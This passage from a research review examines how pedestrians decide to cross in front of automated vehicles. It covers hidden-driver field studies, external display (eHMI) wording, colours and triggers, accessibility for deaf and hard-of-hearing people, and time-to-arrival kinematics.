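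Again, what people said didn't match what they did. Most reported that the car's appearance had influenced them. eDriving, a driver-safety company that summarised the experiment, says 83% noticed before deciding to cross that the driver was doing something else, which would be 20 of the 24 participants. It says about 29%, which would be seven, felt more uncertain than with a traditional vehicle, though people can feel more uncertain and still require the same gap.

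The driver's seat was never empty in this experiment, so the results apply more to a Level 3 car whose occupant is texting than to a driverless taxi. About half of the participants thought the car had driven automatically at least some of the time.

In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2019) tested a car with a hidden driver and no eHMI in everyday traffic. Every pedestrian crossed in front of the car. A few were surprised, but others did not notice that it seemed to be driverless. *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), a video paper on hidden-driver encounters at a crosswalk, reports that people crossed with "little hesitation" and that most paid little attention to the car's autonomous appearance.

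People who failed to notice the empty seat can't have been waiting for a nod from the driver, or they would have found out that nobody was there to give it. But their behavior doesn't show how people react once they know that the car is driverless. The Stanford study is more informative about that because most of the people interviewed had noticed, although the large stickers on its car made it less typical of ordinary traffic.

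Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, used the same method to observe 130 people in the Netherlands and concluded that pedestrians did change their behaviour when they met a hidden-driver car. Groups looked at the hidden-driver car for longer than people on their own did, but at a normal car for less time. People in a group have more reason to point out something strange, so this looks more like shared curiosity than a search for permission to cross.

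In *¡Vamos!*, Currano, Park and colleagues (2018) also observed people in Mexico encountering apparently driverless cars. According to Large and colleagues, who cite the study, some pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors. People who deliberately test whether a car will stop aren't too frightened to cross without an acknowledgement, though the test may be their way of seeking one.

The largest set of crossings comes from the Nottingham videos, in which Large and colleagues coded the behaviour of 520 pedestrians. Of these, 99 met the car with no eHMI switched on, and one of the 99 crossed behind it. Over 80% of pedestrians kept a steady pace as they crossed, with or without an eHMI. The hidden driver always gave way, braked gently and kept to the campus limit of 20 mph (32 km/h). Most of the crossings were at zebras, where pedestrians in Britain expect cars to yield anyway.

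*Wait or cross?* summarises a virtual-reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues in Versailles that gives reason not to treat these findings as settled. Thirty younger and 30 older people faced a mixture of automated and ordinary cars on a two-way street. They started later and took longer to cross in front of the automated cars. But they tended to accept shorter gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car was approaching in the far lane. The critical problem was in the far lane, where an acknowledgement from the nearer car would not have protected them.

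### The Chemnitz shuttle studies

Hiding a driver changes what pedestrians believe about the car and may also change how it moves, since a driver peering through a seat cover could brake more carefully than usual. In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and the Technical University of Berlin tested a shuttle's operating mode and movement on a campus in Chemnitz. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, gives the preliminary results.

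In one study, researchers simulated automated, manual and remote operation of a shuttle and had it approach participants at different speeds. Participants rated the encounter and were asked how they intended to cross. They generally found the encounters safe, comfortable and efficient, and felt that they were making their own decisions. At higher speeds, they felt slightly less safe and comfortable but thought the encounter was more efficient. The type of operation made no significant difference to their experience.

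In another study, researchers varied how the automated shuttle braked and how far away it stopped, and both substantially affected how pedestrians perceived the encounter. If these results hold up, a company that wants pedestrians to feel comfortable may gain more from adjusting how its vehicles brake than from making up for the missing driver. Likewise, in the Stanford encounters, people coped with the empty seat, but some became confused when the car lurched forward.

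It's too early to put much weight on the lack of difference between operating modes. The results are preliminary, and their significance depends on the number of participants and how large a difference the study could have detected. The study also collected ratings on a campus rather than observing people crossing in traffic. Participants could assume that the researchers would not let the shuttle hit them, whoever was supposed to be driving.

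### Automated vehicles in ordinary traffic

Observations of automated vehicles on public streets don't rely on a driver in costume or a campus setting, but there are few so far. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compared automated and human-driven vehicles in mixed urban traffic. The automated vehicles drove gradually and kept larger gaps from other vehicles when leaving junctions, yet pedestrians slowed down when they encountered them. According to the paper, this was likely because the automated vehicles gave no visible sign of yielding.

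Supporters of acknowledgement would predict that explanation, but the traffic data can't confirm it. Pedestrians may have slowed to look at an unusual vehicle, or because they couldn't tell what a car creeping up to the crossing would do. They may also have had good reason to be careful. The analysis found 15 cases in which an automated vehicle was in the crossing area while a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider was moving through it, although human-driven vehicles did this more often. Relative to their numbers, automated vehicles had more encounters than human-driven ones in which one road user reached a spot less than five seconds after the other had left it.

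*Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) uses the recorded paths of pedestrians meeting an automated vehicle at crossings away from junctions to model each moment at which they speed up or slow down. Several aspects of distance, timing and perception may influence these changes, but the model performed modestly and the paper describes its findings as not definitive. The model leaves out nearby cars, cyclists and other pedestrians, so someone who slowed for a van in the next lane could appear to have slowed for the automated vehicle.

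These traffic data also can't show what a pedestrian was hoping to see. Individual reports can, but they have their own problems. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes an informal test by the columnist Geoffrey Fowler of cars run by Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company. He stepped onto a marked crossing, looked at the car and waited for it to stop. In one week he recorded over a dozen that drove past. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross.

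Fowler was looking for failures, so his count doesn't show how often they happen, but it illustrates a possible misunderstanding. A pedestrian who steps out and then waits may be asking the car to stop, while the software may treat the pause as evidence that they aren't going to cross. A lamp showing that the car had detected Fowler would have helped him little, because he needed to know whether the car would yield.

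Researchers also need to know what the same pedestrians would have done in front of a human driver. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) identifies a lack of controlled comparisons between automated and human-driven vehicles, and adds that most studies cover typical crossings, not emergencies. Street observations may eventually provide this data, but pedestrians who meet driverless taxis every day learn from them, and what they learn may differ between companies.

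### Why people may want a signal they can do without

Many people would like a driverless car to acknowledge them, or at least communicate with them, but the evidence that they need this in order to cross is much weaker. In the hidden-driver studies, nearly everyone crossed in front of a car that gave no acknowledgement, including many who had noticed that the driver's seat looked empty.

Courtesy probably explains part of the wish. At Nottingham, 63 of the 520 pedestrians gestured at the car, and 47 of those gestures were apparently thanks, made during or after the crossing. In the condition with no eHMI, nine of 99 gestured, a higher share than the 4% to 6% counted in ordinary street traffic. But this car always gave way, so people had more reason to give thanks, and some may have believed it had a driver. People who usually thank drivers may well want the car to respond, even though they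 have already decided to cross by then.

Novelty makes what people say and do harder to interpret. Someone meeting a driverless car for the first time may look longer, ask for more reassurance or take a photograph, and all of these reactions could fade with experience. Novelty could also make people bolder. Rothenbücher and colleagues found that pedestrians forgave the car's mistakes, as if it were still learning. People may be less patient with a commercial driverless taxi that blocks their way.

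Pedestrians in the hidden-driver studies also had few reasons to hold back. At Stanford and Nottingham, they had priority at most of the crossings, and the hidden driver intended to stop for them. When a car has visibly stopped at a zebra crossing, an acknowledgement adds little to what the pedestrian already knows. It might add more on a road where the car has priority and slows for no obvious reason, and people there who want reassurance can wait for the car to pass.

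Deadlocks, where it is unclear who should go, are probably rare, so small studies are likely to miss them. If one encounter in a hundred ended in a deadlock, a study of 67 people would most likely record one or none. The closest the Stanford study came to a deadlock was when the car restarted, which the team had planned. Two people then looked for a driver, much as Dey and Terken would expect when a car behaves oddly, but two people are little evidence on which to base a design.

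The studies may also have missed the people who need acknowledgement most. Videos of people crossing leave out anyone frightened enough to take another street. The pedestrians studied at Stanford and Nottingham were also mainly young and used to new technology, and two-thirds of Nottingham's survey respondents were between 18 and 24. The people Empa's researchers saw looking for someone in control were older. In Versailles, however, Dommes and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older participants in how receptive they were to automated vehicles.

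## How the vehicle produces a signal and what it says

Before an eHMI can give a useful signal, sensors have to detect a person, software has to predict whether that person will cross, and a planner has to choose between yielding and driving on. A trigger rule then turns the choice into a message, which a lamp, screen or loudspeaker presents. Pedestrians see or hear only the message, so they cannot tell from it whether an earlier step went wrong.

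### From the sensor to the sign

*Pedestrian notifications* (Urmson, Mahon and colleagues, 2015) is a patent that describes the whole process by which a vehicle signals to pedestrians. Google filed for it in December 2013, received it in February 2015 and transferred it to Waymo in 2017.

In the patent, a laser scanner on the car returns a cloud of points. The computer groups neighbouring points into objects, estimates each object's size, position and speed, and compares it with models of known types. For example, for an object about 14 by 8 inches and 5 feet tall (36 by 20 by 152 cm), the model gives a 99% probability of a pedestrian and 0.5% each for a cyclist and a vehicle.

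The computer then predicts whether the person will cross, using their heading, speed and distance from the road. It may treat someone as trying to cross if they are standing at or near a marked crossing, or walking into the road elsewhere. It assumes the person will go straight across the road or, if they have already started, continue on their current heading. It needs to plan a response only if this path meets the car's route.

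The planner first checks whether slowing down would give the pedestrian enough time to cross. In the patent's example, this means at least 30 seconds without the car coming within 20 feet (6 metres). If slowing isn't enough, the planner checks whether the car can stop without braking so hard that it skids or frightens people. If it can't, the car may continue. Whichever plan is chosen, the car carries it out and announces it.

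To announce what the car will do, Urmson and colleagues propose electronic signs, spoken phrases such as "safe to cross" and "coming through", a robotic hand, or robotic eyes to show that the car "sees" the pedestrian. One of their signs, a picture of a stop sign on the side of the car, means that the car is not going to stop, but a pedestrian could just as reasonably take it to mean that the car is stopping.

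The patent contains no tests. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter later included two of its drawings in an online survey of 28 images, videos and drawings from industry (*Survey on eHMI concepts*, 2019). They found that patent drawings were generally hard to understand, possibly because they were so abstract.

Prediction is probably the hardest step. Pedestrians sometimes gesture to ask what a car will do, but the 2021 review *eHMI* describes these gestures as usually too subtle and ambiguous for the sensors of the time.

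### What sets off the message

What a lamp means depends on which stage of the vehicle's processing designers connect it to. A lamp that lights up on detection shows only that the sensors have found someone. If the lamp is instead triggered by the planner's decision to yield, it forecasts what the car will do. The pedestrian sees this signal early, perhaps before the car has begun to slow, but the plan can change if a cyclist appears or the pedestrian hesitates.

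A lamp connected to the brakes shows that the car is already braking. But it lights up later than a signal that the car is about to brake, and it doesn't show why the car is braking. At the junction in Leeds that Lee and colleagues observed, a front brake lamp would have lit up about twice as often for other traffic as for a pedestrian at the kerb.

Some designs make these meanings hard to tell apart. In one, a cyan square at the bottom of the windscreen appears when the car detects a pedestrian, points towards them and follows them across the road. The square is meant to show that the car will yield, but people see a sign that it has detected someone. Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, asked two online focus groups to compare it with five other visual designs. Six of the 12 participants were deaf or hard of hearing, and the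 others worked in fields such as accessibility and vehicle interface design. The square came last, with a mean rank of 5.50 out of six, and scored 1.90 out of 5 for how understandable it was.

The simplest trigger for a signal is a fixed distance from the pedestrian. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used one as a comparison in a virtual-reality experiment. The car approached at 7 metres per second and displayed the word "WALK" 25 metres from the pedestrian, but didn't begin to brake until 15 metres. For about 1.4 seconds, it displayed "WALK" while still travelling at full speed. The message was true, because the researchers had programmed the car to yield, but the pedestrian couldn't confirm it from the car's motion during that time.

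A message can be more reassuring when it comes on later. *Supplementary data for the paper 'How should external Human-Machine Interfaces behave?'* (Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues) describes an online experiment with 1,434 people in which the eHMI came on when the car was 35 or 50 metres away. When the car yielded, a green or cyan "WALK" made people feel safer if it came on at 35 metres rather than 50. This may be because a sign that changes while someone is watching is easier to notice than one that has been on all along.

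### Showing a message only when it is needed

A car that signals at a fixed distance gives its message to everyone, including people who have already worked out what the car will do. Sun and colleagues designed software that estimates whether the pedestrian and the car already agree about who goes first, and displays a message only if they don't.

The estimate starts from a quantity they call cooperative acceleration:

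a = 2(d − vT) / T²

From the pedestrian's side, T is the time the pedestrian needs to reach the point where the two paths cross, d is the car's distance from that point and v is the car's speed. The result is the constant acceleration that would bring the car to the point at the same moment as the pedestrian. If the car is 40 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), and the pedestrian is two seconds from the crossing point, the car would have to accelerate at 2(40 − 16.7)/4, or about 11.7 metres per second squared. An ordinary car can't do this, so the pedestrian will get there first. A large negative value means the car would have to brake hard to arrive as late as the pedestrian, so the car will probably go first. The software also makes the calculation from the car's side, to find how much the pedestrian would have to speed up or slow down.

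Sun and colleagues examined which values go with which outcome in 275 close encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, drawn from drone recordings of junctions without traffic lights. They trained a support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary between two classes, to separate cases where the pedestrian went first from those where the pedestrian yielded. It classified about 95% of cases correctly from the pedestrian's side and 96% from the vehicle's. The recordings show ordinary German traffic, so the boundary for the "automated" vehicle reflects how human drivers behave.

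The two boundaries give four possible states. In two of them, the pedestrian's and the car's actions are compatible because one is going and the other is yielding. The display comes on only in the other two, when both are yielding, which risks a deadlock, or both are going, which risks a collision.

Sun and colleagues also calculate a cooperation score to measure how firmly the vehicle and the pedestrian agree. They convert the vehicle's and the pedestrian's distances from the boundaries into numbers between 0 and 1, s and p respectively, with 0.5 at the boundary. The score is s(1 − p) + p(1 − s). If s is 0.95 and p is 0.05, the score is 0.905, just above 0.9, the threshold at which the software treats the two as agreeing. If both are 0.9, the score is 0.18.

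When both numbers are on the same side of 0.5, the score can't exceed 0.5, so every disagreement falls below the 0.9 threshold. The threshold could therefore make a difference only when the two agree weakly, and the published rules don't specify what the display should do in that case.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 32 people in virtual reality. Each participant crossed a two-lane road under six conditions, which combined two behaviours of the automated car (yielding or driving through) with three interfaces (no eHMI, a fixed-distance eHMI or the intent-recognition system). A human-driven car approached in the opposite lane. The table gives mean results for the yielding car. Crossing onset time is measured here from the pedestrian's first look at the car to their first step.

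| Measure | No eHMI | Fixed distance | Intent recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing onset time | 6.90 s | 5.44 s | 4.79 s |
| Time spent looking at the car | 5.79 s | 5.04 s | 4.18 s |
| Perceived safety (0 to 10) | 6.44 | 7.47 | 7.66 |
| Own rating of attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.31 | 6.25 | 7.00 |

The last row is the best argument for intent recognition. People felt the fixed-distance sign distracted them from the rest of the road, and the new system mostly avoided this problem. But the system showed "WALK" in every trial where the car yielded, so its advantage in those trials can only have come from timing, not from leaving out unnecessary messages.

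It was more selective when the car drove through, showing "DON'T WALK" in 17 of 32 trials. Participants stopped after 2.17 seconds, compared with 2.96 seconds with the fixed-distance sign. But the fixed-distance sign left more time between when the pedestrian and the automated car would reach the same point. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller number of warnings. Leaving out warnings that pedestrians probably don't need may demand less of their attention, but it seems to have reduced the safety margin here.

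Another drawback of a selective display is that when it is blank, a pedestrian can't tell whether the software has classed them as already in agreement with the car or has failed to detect them.

### "Walk" or "will stop"

Besides setting the rule that triggers a message, the designer has to choose what the message says. Sun and colleagues used instructions, but most published advice favours messages about the vehicle's state, such as "stopping". Experiments suggest that vehicle-state messages are somewhat less clear than instructions.

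Bazilinskyy and colleagues compared the two kinds in a second online survey. They analysed answers from 1,319 people in 75 countries, who looked at a photograph of a car approaching on a Dutch road. A display on the front of the car was green, white or red, and either read "WALK", "DON'T WALK", "WILL STOP" or "WON'T STOP" or had no text. For each of the 15 versions, respondents said whether they would feel safe to cross. The table shows the share who answered yes.

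| Display | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| "WALK" | 85.6% | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| "WILL STOP" | 69.5% | 66.2% | 56.9% |
| No text | 24.7% | 14.7% | 19.6% |

When the messages were shown in green, 16 percentage points more people said they would feel safe crossing with "WALK" than with "WILL STOP". The negative messages worked about equally well. Depending on the message, 74% to 77% of people said they would not feel safe crossing in front of the car, while 17% to 20% said they would.

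Eisma, Reiff and colleagues report a similar result in *Supplementary data for the paper 'External human-machine interfaces'*, from an experiment that measured 103 people's decisions, response times and eye movements. They compared the instructions "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" with the descriptions "BRAKING" and "DRIVING", and also tested "GO" and "STOP", which could refer to either the car or the pedestrian. People found the instructions clearer, and took "GO" and "STOP" to refer to themselves. Longer text such as "DON'T WALK" caused more eye movements but didn't slow people's responses.

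A pedestrian who reads "will stop" has to work out what the car's plan means for them, whereas "walk" is a direct instruction of a kind they already know from traffic lights. But both experiments used still images, so participants didn't have to judge the message against the car's speed. People can also find a message clear and still misunderstand it, so Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt treat objective comprehension and subjective comprehensibility as separate measures in *External Human-Machine-Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*.

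The main objection to "walk" is that the car doesn't control other traffic. The ADS can make "will stop" true by braking, but it can't make it safe to walk in front of a car in the next lane. Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that a green figure at a pedestrian crossing is also an instruction, but it belongs to a set of signals that also controls the traffic. In the yielding trials by Sun and colleagues, "WALK" appeared while a human-driven car was coming the other way at 7 metres per second. A participant who obeyed the sign without checking for traffic could have walked into that car's path.

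Telling pedestrians to walk also raises practical problems. To display "walk", the car must recognise a pedestrian as well as track its own state, which is all that "braking" requires, and several people may each think the message is for them. If someone obeys the sign and another car hits them, the manufacturer may be liable. Participants in both focus groups held by Xu and colleagues opposed giving crossing advice, and one participant, a researcher, argued that the choice "has to be down to the pedestrian". Xu and colleagues also cite Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), Volvo and an ISO technical report in support of showing the vehicle's state or intention instead.

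A statement about what the car will do seems a better choice than an instruction, even though it is less clear. About two-thirds of people felt safe with a white or green "WILL STOP" without any training, and people who saw the message every day would probably understand it better. But some pedestrians may still not check the other lane, because many will read the statement as an instruction anyway.

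### Lights, words, pictures and sounds

The same message can reach a pedestrian through different channels. Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked 1,466 people to rate the clarity of industry concepts from 1 to 5. Designs with text generally received the highest ratings, and designs based on light received relatively low ones. The comparison was uneven because some companies had published a polished video and others a single drawing, but the pattern agrees with the more controlled survey of wording.

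**Light bands.** Pedestrians can notice a light from far away, even in peripheral vision, and manufacturers can fit small lamps into a car more easily than a screen. In a virtual reality study by Xu and colleagues that recorded gaze, participants tended to look at the light band while the car was far away and at the text or symbol as the car came closer.

Pedestrians have to learn what a light means. Some respondents in the industry survey described the displays, especially the light-based ones, as sensors or scanners. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin in which a steady green strip meant that the car was waiting and a fast-moving red one meant that it was driving. Participants understood the two signals the other way round. People can learn an unfamiliar pattern in a few trials, as De Clercq and colleagues found, but this helps only if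 the next car uses the same pattern.

**Text.** Words need the least explanation if the pedestrian can read the language. Respondents from English-speaking countries rated text as clearer than other respondents did, although both groups rated it above the other channels. These ratings probably understate the language problem, because the survey questions were in English. One of Xu and colleagues' participants, who used British Sign Language, pointed out that English isn't the preferred language of some deaf people who sign.

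Distance is the other limitation. Whether someone can read a letter depends on its visual angle, which for small angles is its height divided by the viewing distance. On a standard eye chart, a person with normal vision can just make out letters that span 5 arcminutes, or one-twelfth of a degree. Suppose someone at the kerb needs letters four times that size to read them at a glance. A letter 10 cm high spans 20 arcminutes (0.0058 radians) at a distance of 0.10/0.0058, or about 17 metres. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers that distance in about two seconds.

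The letters would have to be about 23 cm high to be readable from 40 metres. If each character and its spacing took up four-fifths of that height, "WALK" would be 74 cm wide and "DON'T WALK" about 1.9 metres, roughly the width of a car. Rain, glare and poor eyesight would shorten the reading distance. Text on a car is therefore most useful for confirming what a pedestrian has already seen the car begin to do.

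**Symbols.** Pedestrians don't need to know a particular language to understand a picture, and research on road signs suggests people can make out icons from further away than words. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite evidence that people seeing an icon for the first time take longer to interpret it and make more mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, the car showed a standing figure while slowing and a walking figure once it had stopped. Almost half of the 32 participants said the symbols could be unclear, especially the standing figure.

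Seven participants treated the figures as traffic signs and took the walking figure as advice to cross. Xu and colleagues had made both figures cyan and left out the usual sign shapes to avoid this. They now recommend against symbols that look like traffic signs unless the public learns what they mean on a vehicle, or regulations make them part of the traffic system.

**Projections.** A zebra crossing projected onto the road was the clearest design without text. A video of a Mercedes-Benz version scored 4.33 out of 5, close to the overall winner's 4.43. Pedestrians already know what a zebra crossing is, but the stripes wrongly suggest that all traffic will give way. Xu and colleagues showed their focus groups a different version, which projected arrows up to 10 metres ahead of the car and a line where it would stop. A lamp can't show this, but the groups ranked the design only fourth of six.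 A projection also has to stand out against the road surface in daylight.

**Eyes and faces.** The concept that scored 4.43 was a video of a small Daimler car with animated eyes, but it also displayed the words "go ahead". Eyes and smiles without text did much worse, with the videos ranking 12th and 14th of the 28 items and the still images 19th and 20th. In Xu and colleagues' focus groups, a mouth that turned into a smile when the car yielded ranked fifth of six. People easily recognise a smile, but they have to guess that it means the car will stop.

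**Sound.** A sound can reach someone who isn't looking at the car, but abstract sounds mean different things to different people. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues in which some people heard a bell as calm and friendly and others as an urgent warning. Speech is easier to understand, but only for people who know the language, and it has to compete with traffic noise. It would also add to that noise, and more than 20% of Europeans already live with harmful levels of noise from transport. In a queue of cars, it would be hard to tell which one was speaking.

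### Why many designers choose cyan

Most road users associate green with going and red with stopping, but when these colors appear on a moving car, it isn't clear who should go or stop. A green lamp could mean that the pedestrian may walk or that the car is driving on. When Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed people a display with a red light and no text, one respondent asked, "For whom is red?" About a quarter of respondents weren't sure whether they would feel safe crossing in front of the displays without text.

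Cyan, a blue-green, avoids these associations because traffic signs don't yet use it. Supporters also argue that it is easy to see and that people with colour-deficient vision can see it. Several companies chose cyan or turquoise for the concepts in the 2019 survey, and both the light band and the text in Xu and colleagues' experiment were cyan.

A neutral colour, however, doesn't reinforce the message. Green made people more willing to cross than white did, whether the text was "WALK" or "WILL STOP", while red made them less willing. Most people therefore seem to apply the colour to themselves, as they would at a traffic light. Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues concluded from their larger experiment that designers may have to avoid cyan. Cyan seems best suited to an ADS marker lamp, which shouldn't signal anyone to stop or go. For a yielding message, designers have to weigh green's stronger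 effect against the chance that someone will think it applies to the car, and they have to stay within the lighting rules.

### People whom a single channel leaves out

A blind pedestrian cannot use a light, written word or picture. Xu and colleagues report that blind and partially sighted participants in a workshop run by Colley and colleagues preferred speech to other sounds. A follow-up in virtual reality suggested that longer spoken messages could reduce mental effort. However, in an online video survey by Haimerl and colleagues that included people with intellectual disabilities, designs that used only sound did worse than visual designs or combinations of the two.

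There is much less evidence about children. Young children can't read text, and a child may not know that a moving light has a meaning. Some adult participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment guessed that symbols or speech would help children. An instruction such as "walk" might be particularly risky for a child who obeys it without checking the other lane.

The absence of a driver may matter more to deaf pedestrians than to most others. Xu and colleagues cite a field study by Pecchini and Giuliani in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people deliberately sought eye contact with drivers and used hand gestures to get them to slow down or stop. They were also particularly cautious about vehicles coming toward them, which they might not hear.

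Xu and colleagues tested visual and spoken messages with 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and 16 hearing people in Britain. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and walked on a special platform to cross a two-lane road without traffic lights. Ten vehicles came along the near lane at 40 to 50 km/h. Only the one automated vehicle stopped, although the researchers had told participants that any of the vehicles might.

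The automated car showed either no visual signal, a light band alone, a light band with text, or a light band with a symbol. The band pulsed while the car slowed and stayed on once it had stopped, and the text changed from "SLOWING" to "STOPPED". Each version ran with and without a voice that announced that the car was decelerating and then that it had stopped. Each participant crossed twice under each of the eight combinations, for 512 crossings in total. Participants who normally wore hearing aids or implants in the street wore them in the experiment. The table gives means for both groups together, with crossing onset time measured from the moment the car began to slow.

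| Visual eHMI | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Crossing onset time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 0.27 | 7.10 s |
| Light band | 3.78 | 1.30 | 6.36 s |
| Light band and symbol | 4.25 | 2.01 | 6.09 s |
| Light band and text | 4.30 | 2.12 | 6.03 s |

All three visual designs led people to start crossing sooner, and adding text or a symbol to the light band further increased trust and perceived safety. Speech also improved the ratings, raising perceived safety from 1.17 to 1.68, but did not significantly affect when people stepped out or where they looked. There were no collisions. The visual designs did not differ significantly in how often people stepped out before the car had fully stopped.

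The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the automated car for an average of 4.95 seconds, compared with 3.32 seconds for the hearing participants. Xu and colleagues suspect that the longer looks reflect caution. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were also older, with a mean age of 46 compared with 26. Age could explain some or all of the difference in looking time.

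The light band alone probably did not affect the two groups' sense of safety differently. The mean rating rose by 1.03 in both, from 0.60 to 1.63 among hearing people and from −0.07 to 0.96 among deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Xu and colleagues conclude that the band made only hearing people feel safer, because only their change was statistically significant. The more notable difference is that deaf and hard-of-hearing people gave lower ratings when there was no visual signal.

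In the interviews, all 16 hearing participants but only nine of the deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear the voice. None of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words by ear. Two heard a sound but could tell what it meant only when the text on the car helped them match it to a message. The other two heard nothing during the experiment, though one could hear the message when the researchers replayed it afterward. This person may have missed it the first time because they were concentrating on crossing.

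Even so, three of the four signers thought the car should speak, because speech would help other people. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants as a group rated the need for visual signals at 6.44 out of 7 and the need for sound at 4.31, though their views on sound varied widely. Hearing participants rated the two needs at 5.88 and 5.06.

Of the 32 participants, 24 said they had relied mainly on the eHMI to decide when to cross, and only three said they had relied mainly on the car's motion. People who met the hidden-driver car in Nottingham said almost the opposite. The experiment encouraged reliance on the eHMI because the signals were never wrong and the only car that could show one was also the only car that stopped. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which signals people can perceive than of how much they would rely on them in traffic.

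Xu and colleagues recommend starting with a light band and text, and adding sound as a second channel. They also advise using the same plain words on the display and in speech. A pedestrian can then use whichever signal they can perceive, and someone who catches only part of the spoken message can check it against the display. The combination still needs testing with blind people and children, and on streets where several cars may signal at once.

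## How pedestrians combine the signal with the car's motion

By the time an eHMI lights up, a pedestrian may already know from the car's motion whether it will stop. How much the signal adds depends on what the pedestrian has already learned from that motion.

### Time to arrival

The gap that a pedestrian judges is the car's time to arrival, which researchers write as τ, the Greek letter tau. For a car at distance d and speed v,

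τ = d/v

For a car 40 metres away at 30 km/h, τ is 4.8 seconds. If it holds its speed, τ falls by one second every second. If it brakes, τ falls more slowly. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed shrinks at the deceleration a, so differentiating d/v gives

dτ/dt = (−v² + d·a)/v² = −1 + d·a/v²

Without braking, a is zero and τ changes at a rate of −1. A car with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If this is exactly the distance to the pedestrian, d·a/v² equals one half, and τ changes at a rate of −0.5 throughout the approach. A rate between −1 and −0.5 means the car is slowing, but not hard enough to stop in time. If the rate is above −0.5, the car will stop short of the pedestrian.

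In principle, then, someone could recognise a yielding car by how fast τ is falling. But τ does keep falling for most of the time that the car is braking. If the car is going to stop s metres short of the pedestrian,

τ = v/2a + s/v

When a car brakes steadily to a stop, its time to arrival (τ), which is its distance from the pedestrian divided by its current speed, falls until the car is twice as far from the pedestrian as its stopping point. It then climbs steeply as the speed approaches zero. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, used a simulated car that in its slowest version approached at 25 mph (40 km/h), began to brake 38.5 metres from the pedestrian and stopped 2.5 metres away. Its τ is 3.4 seconds when braking begins, falls to 1.7 seconds over the next 4.7 seconds, and rises only in the last 1.7 seconds before the car stops. Judged by τ alone,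 the opportunity to cross gets worse for almost three-quarters of the manoeuvre, although the car is yielding throughout.

### Why slowing is hard to see from afar

Pedestrians can't directly see a car's distance d, speed v or acceleration a. They see an image of the car that grows as it approaches. A car of width w spans an angle of about w/d, which grows at a rate of w·v/d². Because the distance is squared, a car far away barely seems to grow, and a change in its speed makes little visible difference.

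Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 40 metres away and travelling at 40 km/h. One second later, it spans 3.57 degrees of the pedestrian's field of view if it has kept its speed and 3.42 degrees if it has been braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. The difference is only 0.15 degrees, and the pedestrian sees just one of the two images, so cannot compare them. If the car starts from 25 metres away instead, the difference is about 0.6 degrees.

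People are also poor at sensing deceleration. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, explain that an observer has to compare the car's speed at two moments, so gentle braking may take longer to notice. They describe a virtual-reality experiment by Fuest and colleagues in which people took longer to recognise that a car was yielding when it started braking 25 metres away than when it started at 16 metres. This is consistent with their explanation, since a car that starts braking further away can brake more gently. The evidence is mixed, however, because in an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues people noticed a change in the car's movement sooner when it braked early.

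Fuest's participants preferred the early braking even though they were slower to recognise it. Companies therefore can't assume that the most comfortable way of braking is the easiest for pedestrians to recognise. An eHMI might let a car brake gently and still make its intention clear early.

### How much time a lamp can save

Consider a car at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second) that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It stops after 11.1/2.5, or 4.4 seconds, and covers 11.1²/(2 × 2.5), or 24.7 metres. Assume that a pedestrian recognises the braking only after 1.5 seconds. By then the car has covered

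11.1 × 1.5 − ½ × 2.5 × 1.5² = 13.9 metres

This is more than half of its stopping distance, and it is still travelling at about 26 km/h.

A lamp that lights up when braking starts can save the pedestrian at most those 1.5 seconds, minus the time they need to notice the lamp and decide to trust it. If that takes half a second, the lamp saves one second. For someone who would have recognised the braking after 0.8 seconds, it saves only 0.3 seconds.

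An eHMI can save more time only if it signals before the car brakes. De Winter and Dodou describe a virtual-reality experiment in which De Clercq and colleagues tested this. Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car always began braking at 35 metres, while its eHMI changed to "yielding" at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe earlier with the eHMI than without it, and the gain was largest when it changed at 50 metres. At 40 km/h, a car takes about 1.4 seconds to travel the 15 metres between 50 and 35.

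De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because human drivers have few ways to announce that they plan to slow down before they do it. They see the eHMI as an addition to current traffic, not a replacement for the missing driver. But a pedestrian who steps out during those 1.4 seconds relies entirely on the lamp, because the car's motion doesn't yet confirm the signal.

### Crossing as a build-up of evidence

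Pedestrians don't all step out at the same value of τ, and the same person may wait on one occasion and cross on the next. Evidence-accumulation models, which psychologists first developed for simple laboratory choices, are meant to explain both the decision and its timing. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence over time and acts when the total reaches a threshold. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to traffic.

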